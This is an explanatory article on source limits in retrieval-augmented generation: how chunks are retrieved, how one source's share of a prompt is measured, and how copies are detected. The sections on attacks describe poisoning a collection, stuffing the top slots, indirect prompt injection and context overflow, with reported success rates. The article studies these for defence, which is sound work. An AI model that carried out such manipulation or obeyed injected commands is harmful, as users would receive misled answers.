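# Limiting how much of a language model's retrieved context one source can fill

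## How retrieved text reaches a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of text for passages to help answer a question and puts them into a language model's prompt. The model then writes its answer from the question and those passages. Companies use RAG for tasks such as customer support and internal document search because they can change what the system can answer by changing the collection, without retraining the model.

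The passages, called chunks, are pieces of documents, and several can come from the same document, website or publisher. When most of the chunks come from one source, that source can influence the answer more than its evidence warrants. This happens by accident, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately. The simplest countermeasure is a source limit, which allows at most c chunks from one source into the prompt. No published experiment appears to have tested attacks on the same RAG system with and without such a limit, so much of the case for it is inferred from experiments on related questions.

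### From collection to prompt

Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual (2026), in *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Through Chunk Filtering*, divide the procedure into three stages: indexing, retrieval and generation.

Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program cuts each document into chunks, commonly of a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Whole documents may not fit the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. They are also hard to search well. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a single summary of a long document obscures its details behind its main theme. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length, which can split a sentence, so many systems repeat the end of each chunk at the start of the next. The default in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide is 800 tokens per chunk,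 with 400 shared between neighbours, while AWS, Amazon's cloud business, defaults to 300 tokens with 20% overlap in its Bedrock knowledge bases.

An embedding model then turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that works as a position in space. Texts with similar meanings land in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it too, and the retriever compares the question's vector q with each chunk's vector c, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

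similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (length of q × length of c)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In an example from OpenAI, the question "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% against a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969, which shares no words with it, but only 28% against a sentence about eating a moon cake, which shares many.

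The retriever returns the K highest-scoring chunks, called the top K, and each fills one slot. In many systems, the first search fetches a larger pool, which Shah and colleagues put at 50 to 1,000 candidates. A slower model called a re-ranker then reads the question together with each candidate and reorders the pool, and the system keeps the top K. The re-ranker cannot add chunks that the first search missed.

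In the last stage, a program joins the K chunks into one block of text and places it in the prompt with the question. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) compares ways to give a model access to documents. Its baseline joins up to ten chunks in order of score and puts them before the question. OpenAI's file-search tool, as documented for its Assistants product, adds at most 20 chunks by default.

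*Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) still calls embedding search with a fixed K the default, but it presents an agent that searches and reads a document directly, without embeddings or a fixed K. On 51 questions about a 780-page government financial report, the agent answered 58.8% correctly, while embedding search answered 15.7%, or 35.3% after tuning. Ordinary keyword search did about as well as the agent. One source can still crowd out others in such an agent's context window, but without a fixed K there is no set number of slots to divide among sources.

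### Every chunk gets its score alone

The similarity formula scores each chunk against the question without using the other chunks or the document the chunk came from. If the five highest-scoring chunks all come from the same manual, the standard procedure puts all five into the prompt without checking whether they share a source.

Suppose the manual's five chunks score between 0.78 and 0.82, and three independent reports score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. With K = 5, the manual takes every slot. The 0.01 difference between its weakest chunk and the best report determines whether the model reads one source or two, but a gap that small probably does not indicate which text is better evidence.

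Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, describe a mismatch between the retriever, which typically scores documents one at a time, and the model, which answers from the whole set. Re-ranking does not usually fix this. *Beyond Independent Passages* (Ko, Jiang and Cheng, 2025) observes that common re-rankers also score each passage independently and so miss how passages relate to one another. Listwise re-rankers are an exception because they compare all the candidates at once. These could in principle take account of a passage's source, but only if the input includes it and the ranking task rewards its use. Some re-rankers also penalise similar wording or meaning, which is different from counting sources.

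According to OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference, every search result includes a file identifier, a filename and a score. This is enough information to limit how many chunks come from one source, if "source" means a file. The ranking options in the company's guide let developers choose a ranker, set a minimum score and adjust the balance between keyword and semantic matching, but none of them caps the number of chunks per file.

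### How one document fills the slots by accident

The most common reason one source fills much of the retrieved context is its length. A report split into 100 chunks has 100 chances to be retrieved, while a one-page note has one. If the report covers the question's subject, many of its chunks will score well. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), a study of how to store large document collections for a model, found that in two collections of long documents, the top ten chunks came from only four or five documents on average.

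Overlap between chunks adds to this. With 800-token chunks that share 400 tokens, a new chunk starts every 400 tokens, so all the text of a long document except its two ends appears in two chunks. A sentence that answers the question therefore tends to bring both chunks into the results. The AWS default starts a new chunk every 240 tokens with a 60-token overlap, so about a quarter of the text appears twice. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) says overlapping windows make the index two or three times larger and the results more redundant. *AdaGReS* (2025), which proposes a selection method to reduce this redundancy, also lists dense chunking as a cause of near-duplicates in the top K.

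Boilerplate, such as page headers, footers and legal notices, recurs through a document and sometimes through a whole collection. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) ran a standard retriever over 362 documents in a test built on non-disclosure agreements, which are largely uniform apart from names, dates and a few other variables. More than 95% of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong document. When text repeats across files like this, five retrieved chunks can come from five different contracts and still contain nearly the same clause, so counting files would overstate the variety.

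Berdyugina and colleagues compared several filters for removing redundant chunks from a retrieval index. Filters for exact and near-exact copies removed only a limited part of the index. A filter that dropped chunks with an identical set of named people, places and organisations removed roughly 27% to 36% in several configurations, with little change in retrieval quality. They did not measure the effect on a model's answers. These results suggest that most of the redundancy comes from texts that cover the same facts in different words, which a filter for copied wording will miss.

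### Measuring a source's share

Three numbers describe how much of the context a source fills.

A source's share of slots is the number of its chunks in the top K divided by K. For example, a source with four of the top five chunks has a share of 0.8.

A source's share of tokens is the length of its retrieved text divided by the length of all the retrieved text. This equals its share of slots when all chunks are the same size, but the two can differ widely when chunk sizes vary. If five sources fill one slot each, and one chunk has 4,000 tokens while the other four have 250 each, every source has 20% of the slots, but the source with the long chunk has 80% of the tokens. This can happen in practice because OpenAI lets developers set the maximum chunk size for each file, anywhere from 100 to 4,096 tokens.

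The effective number of sources sums up the whole set in one figure. If the sources have shares s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, it is

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If two sources fill 0.8 and 0.2 of the slots, the effective number of sources is 1 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 1.47, which is closer to one than to two. When n sources have equal shares, the effective number is exactly n. The sum of squared shares is the chance that two slots drawn at random, with replacement, come from the same source. Economists use the same sum to measure market concentration.

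| Slots held by each source (K = 10) | Largest share | Distinct sources | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each, ten sources | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 each, five sources | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8, 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

A plain count of distinct sources is a poor guide, as the second and third rows show. Both rows have five sources, but in the third, one source has more text in the prompt than the other four combined. The formula also works on token shares. In the example with the 4,000-token chunk, the effective number of sources is 5 by slots and 1.54 by tokens.

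Overlap between chunks complicates the token count. At OpenAI's default settings, two neighbouring chunks put 1,600 tokens into the prompt, but only 1,200 are distinct because the chunks share 400. Counting the shared tokens twice makes sense if repetition itself affects the model's output, but it overstates how much distinct text the source has contributed.

These figures measure concentration, but someone still has to judge whether a source is over-represented, meaning that its share exceeds what its evidence deserves. That depends on the question. A contract should probably fill every slot when the question is about its terms. But if the question is whether a drug works and the manufacturer's brochure fills four of five slots, the brochure is over-represented.

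### What the attacker can do

Research on attacks against RAG mostly concerns poisoning, the addition of false or hostile text to a collection so that the retriever will return it. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an attack that later papers use as a baseline, the attacker picks a set of questions and a wrong answer for each, then injects N texts per question into the collection. The attacker cannot read the collection, query the language model or see the model's parameters. In the harder "black-box" version, the attacker cannot access the retriever either. In the "white-box" version, the attacker can see the retriever's parameters, but *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the attacker cannot change them or alter users' questions.

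Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, assume that the operator defending the system controls the retriever, the prompt and the model but not everything that enters the collection, which may include wiki edits, indexed web pages and third-party imports. The operator also cannot tell in advance which retrieved passage is hostile.

The threat model for a source limit is an attacker who can add or edit text in the collection but cannot change the retriever, the prompt or the model. Some papers assume less access. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* (2026) can append one document per question but cannot edit or delete existing ones, and the paper leaves open whether any particular deployment would allow even that. A closed collection that staff review line by line, for example, gives an outsider no way in, though a long document can still crowd out the others.

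These threat models specify how many texts an attacker injects, but not how many sources those texts come from. The definition in *PoisonedRAG* covers both N texts on one web page and N texts spread across N unrelated sites. A source limit can restrict the texts in the first case but not in the second, so results from the attack literature are hard to apply to source limits.

### Stuffing and the attacks it resembles

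Stuffing means filling many of the top K slots with text from one source so that this source dominates the answer. Several other attacks also work through retrieved text, and a source limit does little or nothing to stop most of them.

Single-chunk poisoning needs only one slot in the retrieved context. The attacker in *DenialRAG* has one passage of at most 100 words and relies on its claims to mislead the model. A source limit that allows at least one chunk per source will not block it. Zhurekbay and colleagues contrast this attack with the five-text version of *PoisonedRAG*, which improves the odds of retrieval but assumes a stronger attacker. With K = 5, five texts can also fill every slot. If those texts count as one source, the poisoning is also stuffing.

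Prompt injection gives the model a command, such as to ignore its earlier instructions, whereas poisoning gives it false evidence. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, calls prompt injection "indirect" when the command arrives inside a retrieved document. A command can work without filling most of the retrieved slots. Experiments don't always separate the two kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues count two prompt-injection methods among their targeted poisoning attacks because the attacker plants those texts in the collection too.

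Another family of attacks targets many questions at once. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) describes early work that made a small set of hostile passages more likely to be retrieved for questions the attacker had never seen. One such passage might take a single slot for each of a thousand unrelated questions. A limit applied to each prompt separately would not stop it, because the passage takes up only a small share of any one prompt.

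Overflowing the context window is the attack most similar to stuffing. Stuffing excludes rival evidence during selection, by pushing the best independent report down to rank K + 1 so that it never enters the prompt. Overflow acts one step later, when a program packs the selected chunks into a fixed token budget and cuts whatever does not fit. One very long chunk can use up that budget, so catching it takes a limit on tokens rather than on the number of chunks. The survey groups both attacks under "context-construction and packing attacks" and lists source balancing among the remedies. It also notes that these attacks are hard to detect because each document can look harmless and relevant by itself, and the damage comes from the combination.

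## What counts as one source

A source limit works only as well as the system can tell whether two chunks share a source. If "source" means a document, a publisher with five documents can still fill ten slots under a limit of two chunks per source. If it means a publisher, two reporters who investigated the same event separately count as one source when they work for the same company. No definition is right in every case. Where the information originally came from matters most, but it is also the hardest for a program to determine.

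### Seven possible units

| Unit | What a system can observe | What an attacker can fake |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk | Its text and its place in the document | Anything, by writing more text |
| Document | A file identifier | The number of files, by splitting one text |
| Web address | The address itself | The number of addresses that lead to one page |
| Site | The domain name in the address | The number of domains, by registering more |
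| Author or account | A byline or username, if the index stores it | Bylines and extra accounts |
| Owner | Company and domain registers, rarely the text | Separate ownership, through shell companies or private registration |
| Original report | Credits, shared wording, shared figures, publication times | All of these, by removing credits, rewording or backdating |

A chunk is too narrow a unit to count as a source, because a limit that treats every chunk as its own source removes nothing. Two chunks from the same document that agree are also not two pieces of evidence, since a document can repeat a fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 160 questions about long PDF files and found that for about one in five, a fact needed for the answer also appeared in the same document outside the passages marked as evidence.

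Document identifiers are the easiest unit to use, but they depend on how the uploader split up the text. A ten-chapter report can be uploaded as one file or as ten. Web addresses have the same weakness. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. Of these, 85 (33.2%) cited several addresses that traced back to a single origin. The data are mainly Chinese and come from one service, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

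Web search engines have long counted by site. In June 2019, Search Engine Roundtable reported Google's announcement that its top results would usually show no more than two listings from one site, and that subdomains would generally count as part of the main domain. Without the subdomain rule, the owner of one domain could create any number of "sites" for free. But the rule can also group independent sources together, because on some blogging platforms each subdomain belongs to a different person. According to BrightEdge, a search-marketing company, the rule did not combine national domains at launch, so Indeed.com and Indeed.co.uk could still appear in the same results. Zhao and colleagues considered counting distinct websites as their test of independence, but rejected it as uninformative because almost every real set of results passed.

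A byline or username identifies a person only if somebody has checked it, and many chunks have no author listed because the indexing program never stored one. Ownership is harder to determine than authorship because an operator has to look it up outside the text. Under the widest definition, two texts count as one source if they take their information from the same place, regardless of who published them.

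### Evidence roots

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, give this last unit an exact definition. They use "record" for a retrieved piece of text. For a claim c, the root of a record r, written ρ_c(r), is the information-generating process from which r derives its evidence for c. Two records are one source for that claim when

ρ_c(r₁) = ρ_c(r₂)

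There can be far fewer different roots than records. For example, twelve pages that repeat one laboratory measurement are twelve records with one root.

The subscript c matters because whether two documents count as one source depends on the claim. If two magazines review an electric car and both take its range from the manufacturer's brochure, their reviews share a root for the claim about range. But if each magazine times the charging itself, the reviews have separate roots for the claim about charging. Liu and colleagues require each record to have exactly one root per claim, so a document that draws on several roots must first be split into smaller pieces or assigned to a specially defined composite root.

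News articles often draw on several sources. In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) compared 1,037 English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with 237,551 articles from 15 foreign agencies. They report that 52% of the Slovenian articles reuse foreign material, although their own counts after a check on timing give 37% (387 of 1,037). Only 4.4% of the reuse matched one sentence to one sentence. The rest involved sentences with several counterparts, which they attribute to paraphrasing, summarising and merging.

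This makes roots awkward to use for a source limit. The limit has to be applied before the model makes any claim, and it requires one label per chunk, but a label that is right for the car's range will be wrong for its charging time.

Reading the text may not reveal the roots either. Liu and colleagues prove when it can. Take all the situations that could have produced a given number of records. A fixed rule that sees only the text can recover the correct grouping in every situation if and only if, for any two situations w₀ and w₁,

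same text in w₀ and w₁ ⇒ same grouping in w₀ and w₁

A fixed rule gives one output for each input, so if the same text can arise from two different groupings, the rule must be wrong for at least one of them. If the text always determines the grouping, a look-up table from texts to groupings is a rule that works.

Suppose two newspapers each print that a bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day. Both may have copied a city press release, in which case they count as one source, or each may have sent somebody to count, in which case they count as two. If neither article says where the figure came from, the text is the same in both cases. Such cases could plausibly arise in any open collection, and an attacker can create them by leaving out where the information came from. The proof shows that a detector using only text can't be guaranteed to group sources correctly, but it can still be right most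 of the time. Additional information, such as a verified publisher identity, can improve its accuracy by distinguishing cases where the text is the same.

### False splits and false merges

A system that groups chunks by source can make a false split, treating text from one source as if it came from several. It can also make a false merge, treating text from several independent sources as if it came from one.

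If a system retrieves four chunks, two from root A and two from root B, and allows one chunk per source, correct grouping puts one chunk from each root in the prompt. If the system wrongly splits A into two sources, the prompt contains three chunks, two of which repeat each other. If it wrongly merges A and B, the prompt contains only one chunk and leaves out an independent root.

The number of groups can also be right while the grouping is wrong, so an operator who checked only the number of sources would miss the error. Liu and colleagues compare the groupings {1,2}, {3,4} and {1,3}, {2,4}, which both have two groups of two. In the example, the second grouping contains both errors. If chunks 1 and 2 score highest, each is kept as the best of its group, and both slots go to root A.

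A false split of an attacker's text helps the attacker, because each extra "source" gets its own allowance of c chunks. False merges mostly hurt honest sources, though an attacker might also exploit one by getting a rival's report grouped with a hostile copy that ranks higher.

The table compares the number of sources counted under each unit in four hard cases. It assumes that the forum thread is on one page and that each newspaper or site in the other cases contributes one page.

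| Unit | Wire story in 12 newspapers | Forum thread with 50 authors | One owner with 10 sites | Company manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 12 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Site | 12 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Author or account | 1 if all keep the byline | 50 | Up to 10 | 1 |
| Owner | Up to 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original report | 1 | 1 to 50 | 1 to 10 | 1 |

Almost every unit a system can easily observe wrongly splits a wire story into several sources. If twelve newspapers print a news agency's article, a limit by site lets all twelve copies through. But if one of the papers sends its own reporter, that paper's report should count separately. Zhao and colleagues tell their automatic judges to count separate first-hand reports of the same event as separate roots, because each can be used to check the other. A paraphrase with no new fact-gathering counts with the original, and a summary with wording such as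 "multiple outlets report" counts under whatever it summarises.

It is possible to count too few or too many sources in a forum thread. If fifty people each describe how their own washing machine broke down, they are fifty independent sources, and a limit of two per site discards nearly all of them. If they all repeat one rumour, or one person opened all fifty accounts, there is only one source. Usernames are not enough to tell these cases apart. Where anyone can post without an identity check, counting by site is probably the safer error, since comments are easy to plant.

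If ten sites have the same owner and share their articles, counting each site as a separate source is a false split. Counting them as one source because they share an owner is a false merge if each site has a newsroom that does its own reporting. An ownership register can't be used to tell these cases apart because it doesn't record who gathered the facts.

The company manual counts as one source whichever unit is used, but limiting it can still do harm. If the manual is the only authorised source on how to reset a machine, the best context may be five chunks of it. Google's rule of two has an exception for searches where more results from one site are especially relevant, and Search Engine Land's *Google search update aims to show more diverse results* gives searches for a brand as a likely example. Even when a system has identified the source correctly, it still has to determine whether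 the question needs a limit.

### How much news is copied

False splits matter more when copying is common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how common copying was in 200,000 English news articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019.

Their detector breaks the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity of two articles is the Jaccard index of their sets of runs, A and B:

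J(A, B) = number of runs in both / number of distinct runs in either

MinHash estimates this number from short fingerprints, so a program does not have to compare every pair in full. The detector looked only for pairs from different outlets with an estimated index of at least about 0.6, and joined connected pairs into chains.

The analysis linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy in another outlet. These articles formed 12,243 chains, of which 7,550 included two outlets and 165 included between 11 and 50. The true rate is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and left out the matching articles for many copies.

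To find out why articles matched, Metales and colleagues labelled 150 of the detected pairs.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner sharing content | 40 |
| Licensed columns and other syndicated content | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republishing another's article | 1 |
| Detector error | 27 |

All 27 errors came from shared boilerplate such as login pages and paywall notices. Removing lines that occur in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct matches from 82% to 97%, but also missed seven real copies. An AI assistant drafted the labels. Two of the authors then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and agreed with each other every time on whether one text depended on another.

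Counting by site would have treated all 123 real copies as separate sources, because the detector compares only articles from different outlets. Counting by owner would have grouped the 40 pairs labeled as having the same owner. It might also have grouped some of the agency stories, since each pair had only one label and outlets running the same agency story could also share an owner. For most of the rest, a system would have to trace the original report.

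These articles date from before language models made rewriting easy, so the share of dependent articles that look like copies may well be lower now.

### Detecting copies and rewrites

Detectors based on shared wording work well on light edits but can miss full rewrites. Metales and colleagues took 200 articles and edited them as a client newspaper might, removing the agency credit, the first line and the last 30%. The detector still linked 92% to their originals. The researchers then had three language models (phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rewrite the same articles in new words while keeping every fact, name and number. The detector linked none of these 600 rewrites to their originals.

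A 100-word text has 96 runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so the two versions share 91 of their 101 distinct runs, which gives an index of 0.90. Changing every fifth word leaves no run intact, and the index falls to zero.

Copies of a newspaper article often share little wording, even when no language model has rewritten them. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) collected 27,210 articles from American newspapers of 1920 to 1977 and grouped by hand those that came from the same original article. Because editors shortened the stories and scanning introduced errors, on average only 23% of the distinct five-word runs found in either of two copies appeared in both (the Jaccard index). They scored several detectors on agreement with the human grouping, on a scale where 100 is perfect and chance gives about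 0. Two methods based on shared wording scored 73.7 and 75.0. An embedding model trained on pairs of copies scored 91.5, and adding a slower model that reads both texts together raised this to 93.7.

Embeddings compare meaning, so they can also catch rewording. Liu and colleagues wrote 96 sets of four short product texts, with each set restating the same three-fact brief in different genres. Two wording-based methods treated the four texts in every set as separate sources. An embedding model with a similarity threshold of 0.80 grouped the texts correctly in every set. It also kept the texts separate in 96 other sets, where each of the four had an independent origin. But the texts were templates built for the experiment, and Liu and colleagues treat the test as a sanity check.

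In real news, independent reports of the same event also have similar meanings. Across the embedding and other similarity models that Metales and colleagues tried, the median similarity to the original was 0.89 to 0.98 for machine rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports. A threshold low enough to catch most rewrites therefore risks merging independent reports. The risk should be greater in the collections that Cho and Lee describe in *RARE*, such as financial reports, legal codes and patents, where separate documents closely resemble one another.

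Metales and colleagues propose a different signal. A rewrite changes the words but usually keeps the names and numbers, while a second reporter tends to bring new ones, such as another witness or another figure. Let E(o) be the set of named entities (people, places, organisations, dates, amounts and so on) and quotations in an earlier report o, and E(r) the set in a later report r. The novelty of r is the share of its items that o lacks:

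N(r | o) = number of items in E(r) but not in E(o) / number of items in E(r)

If the later report has eight items and two of them are new, its novelty is 0.25. The test flags a report as a copy when its novelty is below 0.4, a threshold set before the first run.

| Later report | Median novelty | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine rewrite by phi4 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Machine rewrite with invented details | 0.31 | 74% |
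| Article by a journalist from the same source | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 0.68 | 1% |

The test does well on plain machine rewrites and flagged only one of 100 independent reports. It fails on natural derivatives (third row), which are articles that a journalist bases on somebody else's story or press release, catching only 11 of 63. Journalists usually add new names and figures when they rework a story, so by this measure their articles look almost as new as independent reporting. Raising the threshold to 0.5 catches 30% of natural derivatives but flags five of the 100 independent reports. The test also doesn't account for what a report asserts about its entities, so it treats "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" as the same.

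No other method in the comparison separated natural derivatives from independent reports well, but shared wording came closest. Given a random derivative and a random independent report, the Jaccard index ranked the derivative as more copy-like 90% of the time, because some derivatives keep long passages of the original. The entity measures did so only 61% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two signals detect different things, so a system would benefit from using both.

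Publication times also help identify copying. Kuntur and colleagues found 8,432 pairs of similar sentences, but only 4,004 remained after they discarded those in which the Slovenian article existed before the foreign one arrived. More than half of the apparent copying was therefore impossible in the direction they were studying, which they could not have learned from similarity scores alone. Timestamps are reliable in an agency's own database but less reliable on the open web, where the publisher writes them.

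A language model can also judge roots directly. Zhao and colleagues trained two small models to decide whether an answer's cited sources have at least two independent roots. The best versions scored 0.89 and 0.90 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Larger models supplied or confirmed the correct labels, and human experts decided which examples to keep, so the scores partly measure agreement between models. The trained models also read a finished answer with its citations, but a source limit would need the sources grouped before the answer is written.

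Even a good detector leaks when an attacker makes many copies. If it catches each copy with probability p and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies escapes is

1 − pⁿ

If a test catches each copy with probability 0.92 and its misses are independent, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten copies. Each missed copy counts as a new source with its own allowance. Misses may cluster in practice, which helps the defender. When Metales and colleagues generated 20 sets of ten plain rewrites, the entity test missed at least one copy in 15% of the sets, compared with the 46% expected if misses were independent.

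### Independence, credibility and truth

Once we find the correct roots, we know how many independent pieces of evidence there are, but not how good each one is or whether the claim is true. A small calculation shows how these three questions differ.

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone reports it, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. Three independent reports multiply the odds by four three times, to 16 to 1, or 94%. One report and two copies of it leave the probability at 50%.

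A source's credibility determines how much it multiplies the odds that a claim is true. A regulator's finding might deserve a factor of 50 and an anonymous post barely more than 1. The number of factors to multiply depends on how many of the sources are independent. The result is only a probability, so a claim at 94% can still be false.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the roots make their errors independently, which the definition used by Liu and colleagues does not require. Two laboratories that each run their own test have separate roots even if both bought the same faulty instrument. Metales and colleagues note that ten independent reports can repeat the same error, and a single report can be right. They also leave open the problem of collusion, in which outlets agree on a false claim but each write their own text, so checking for copying would not detect it.

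A source limit accounts only for whether sources are independent. It allows at most c chunks from each source, whether that source is a regulator or an anonymous blog, and c doesn't change with the question.

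## Why a larger share of the context gives a source more influence

A source's influence is the difference its text makes to the model's answer. Let a be the answer that the source supports, S the source's chunks and R the other chunks in the prompt. Then

influence = P(a | question, R, S) − P(a | question, R)

where P is the probability that the model gives answer a. If the model gives that answer 75% of the time with the source's chunks in the prompt and 30% of the time without them, the source's influence is 45 percentage points.

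Researchers have to measure influence by changing the prompt and comparing the answers, because asking the model what swayed it doesn't work well. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) removed documents one at a time from sets of about nine to find which removal changed the model's probabilities most. Naphade then asked Llama-3.1-70B to name that document. The model named the correct one on 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

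A larger share of the context could increase a source's influence in three ways. The first is crowding out, in which the source's chunks take slots from competing evidence that the model then never reads. The second is repetition, in which the model may give a claim more weight because it appears more often, even though the restatements add no evidence. The third is position. Models may give more weight to the first chunks in a prompt, and a source with many slots is more likely to fill those places.

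The formula above keeps R fixed, so it ignores how S crowds out R. In a working system with a fixed K, every slot S gains comes from R. Swapping five ordinary chunks for five planted ones therefore changes the rival evidence, the number of repetitions and the order at once. Most attack experiments do this, so they show that a large share is dangerous but not which of these changes makes it dangerous.

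### Crowding out

If a source has m chunks that all score higher than the ordinary results, the number of slots it takes is

slots taken = min(m, K)

In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) added documents to a collection of 100,000 and measured how many of the top ten retrieval slots (K = 10) they filled. One added document took one slot, three took three, five took five, and ten took 9.96 on average. The added documents scored about 0.98 for similarity to the target question, while the lowest-scoring document in an ordinary top ten scored about 0.68, so each addition pushed out the lowest-scoring document left in the top ten.

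One experiment used ten fluent planted texts per question, each containing the same invented code as "the correct answer". The texts filled all ten slots in the retrieved context, and Qwen2.5-7B gave the code as its answer for 88% of the questions. It never gave the code without the planted texts, which was certain in advance because the code appeared nowhere else in the collection.

Pathak and Sharma's 88% result reflects repetition as well as crowding out. They tested answers only with ten planted texts, so the context stated the claim ten times and contained nothing that contradicted it. A test with one planted text and nine empty slots would have separated the two effects. The system also had no check on where documents came from, so the result doesn't show what a source limit would have done.

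*PoisonedRAG* contains an older result that comes closer to isolating crowding out. With five texts retrieved (K = 5) and five planted per question, the attack success rate against Google's PaLM 2 was 97%, 99% and 91% on three standard question sets. The success rate rose with the number of planted texts until there were enough to fill all five slots, then levelled off. Raising K above five while keeping five planted texts lowered the success rate.

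Nearly all the planted texts were already in the prompt at K = 5. Raising K to 10 would leave the number of repetitions about the same but add five ordinary texts, cutting the attacker's share from 100% to 50%. The attack weakened as K grew, probably because of the ordinary texts, although the longer prompt could also have had an effect. The researchers also suspected that the model could sometimes answer from the ordinary texts.

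Searching a bigger collection did not have the same effect. The attack succeeded on 95% of one set of questions when the collection was a copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages, and on 97% when the collection had 2.7 million. Extra documents reduce a source's share of the context only if they rank in the top K for the question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes attacks that change answers with one text per question, so an attacker does not always need a large share.

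Crowding out can make answers worse even without an attack. Ross and colleagues asked four models questions about fictional events and gave them up to five documents, each with enough information to answer. They compared copies of one document, paraphrases of it, and documents from different genres, such as a news story and an encyclopedia article.

| Documents given to Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers |
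|---|---|
| One document | 72.6% |
| Five copies of it | 72.1% |
| Five paraphrases of it | 71.6% |
| Five documents from different genres | 87.8% |

The four models answered 12 to 25 percentage points more questions correctly with five different documents than with five copies of one document. Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity of genre, but much of it may have come from including an encyclopedia article, because some genres were much easier for the models to use. Given a single document, Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.6% of questions correctly from an encyclopedia article and only 61.9% from a social media post, and the set of five always included both. Whatever the cause of the gain, filling the slots with copies of a social media post would have kept the more useful document out.

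Agents that search step by step have no fixed K, but their number of steps is limited. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six steps to explore a network of linked evidence. In the basic version, one study supported a claim and one opposed it, so the correct verdict was "mixed". With four more paths to the supporting study, all four agents spent a larger share of their steps on evidence they had already seen, an increase of 6 to 39 percentage points.

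| Agent | Change in share of studies found (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +6.6 | +8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | −11.0 | −11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +24.0 | +30.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | −31.2 | −61.9 |

Accuracy rose when an agent found more of the studies and fell when it found fewer. There were only two studies to find, so missing one lowers the share found by 50 points. If GPT-5-mini always found at least one, the 31.2-point fall in its share means it missed the other in about 62 more of every 100 runs, which almost exactly matches its loss of accuracy. This suggests that the extra paths reduced accuracy by keeping the agent from finding the opposing study. It is less certain that Qwen3-1.7B gained accuracy by finding more studies, because the same change also made it produce far more answers in a valid format.

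### One source repeating itself

To test repetition separately, an experiment has to keep the rival evidence in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) did this with 13 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, building or organisation, and the model had to choose between the two values. Because the entities were invented, the model couldn't answer from memory.

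Each table named its source. When each side had one table, most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways, while the government side kept its single table.

| Change on the social media side | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | 30.04 |
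| Two users each have a copy of the table | 33.90 |
| One table names both users | 6.17 |

In the first two cases, all 13 models came to prefer the social media claim. Naming a second user on the repeated table added about 4 points, while printing the table a second time for the same two users added about 28. The amount of repeated text therefore affected the models much more than the number of sources behind it.

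Telling the models to judge credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training worked better. A version of Gemma-3-4B trained to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and also prompted to consider credibility, had up to 79% less repetition bias. However, an operator who uses somebody else's model may not be able to retrain it.

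The tables were short, and the researchers measured the probability of each answer option without letting the model reason or write a reply. Longer prompts with natural text might give different results.

Wang and colleagues also tested repetition without the exploration. They showed models all five paths at once and asked how probable the claim was. The paths led either to one study or to five, and the evidence was worded the same way in both cases.

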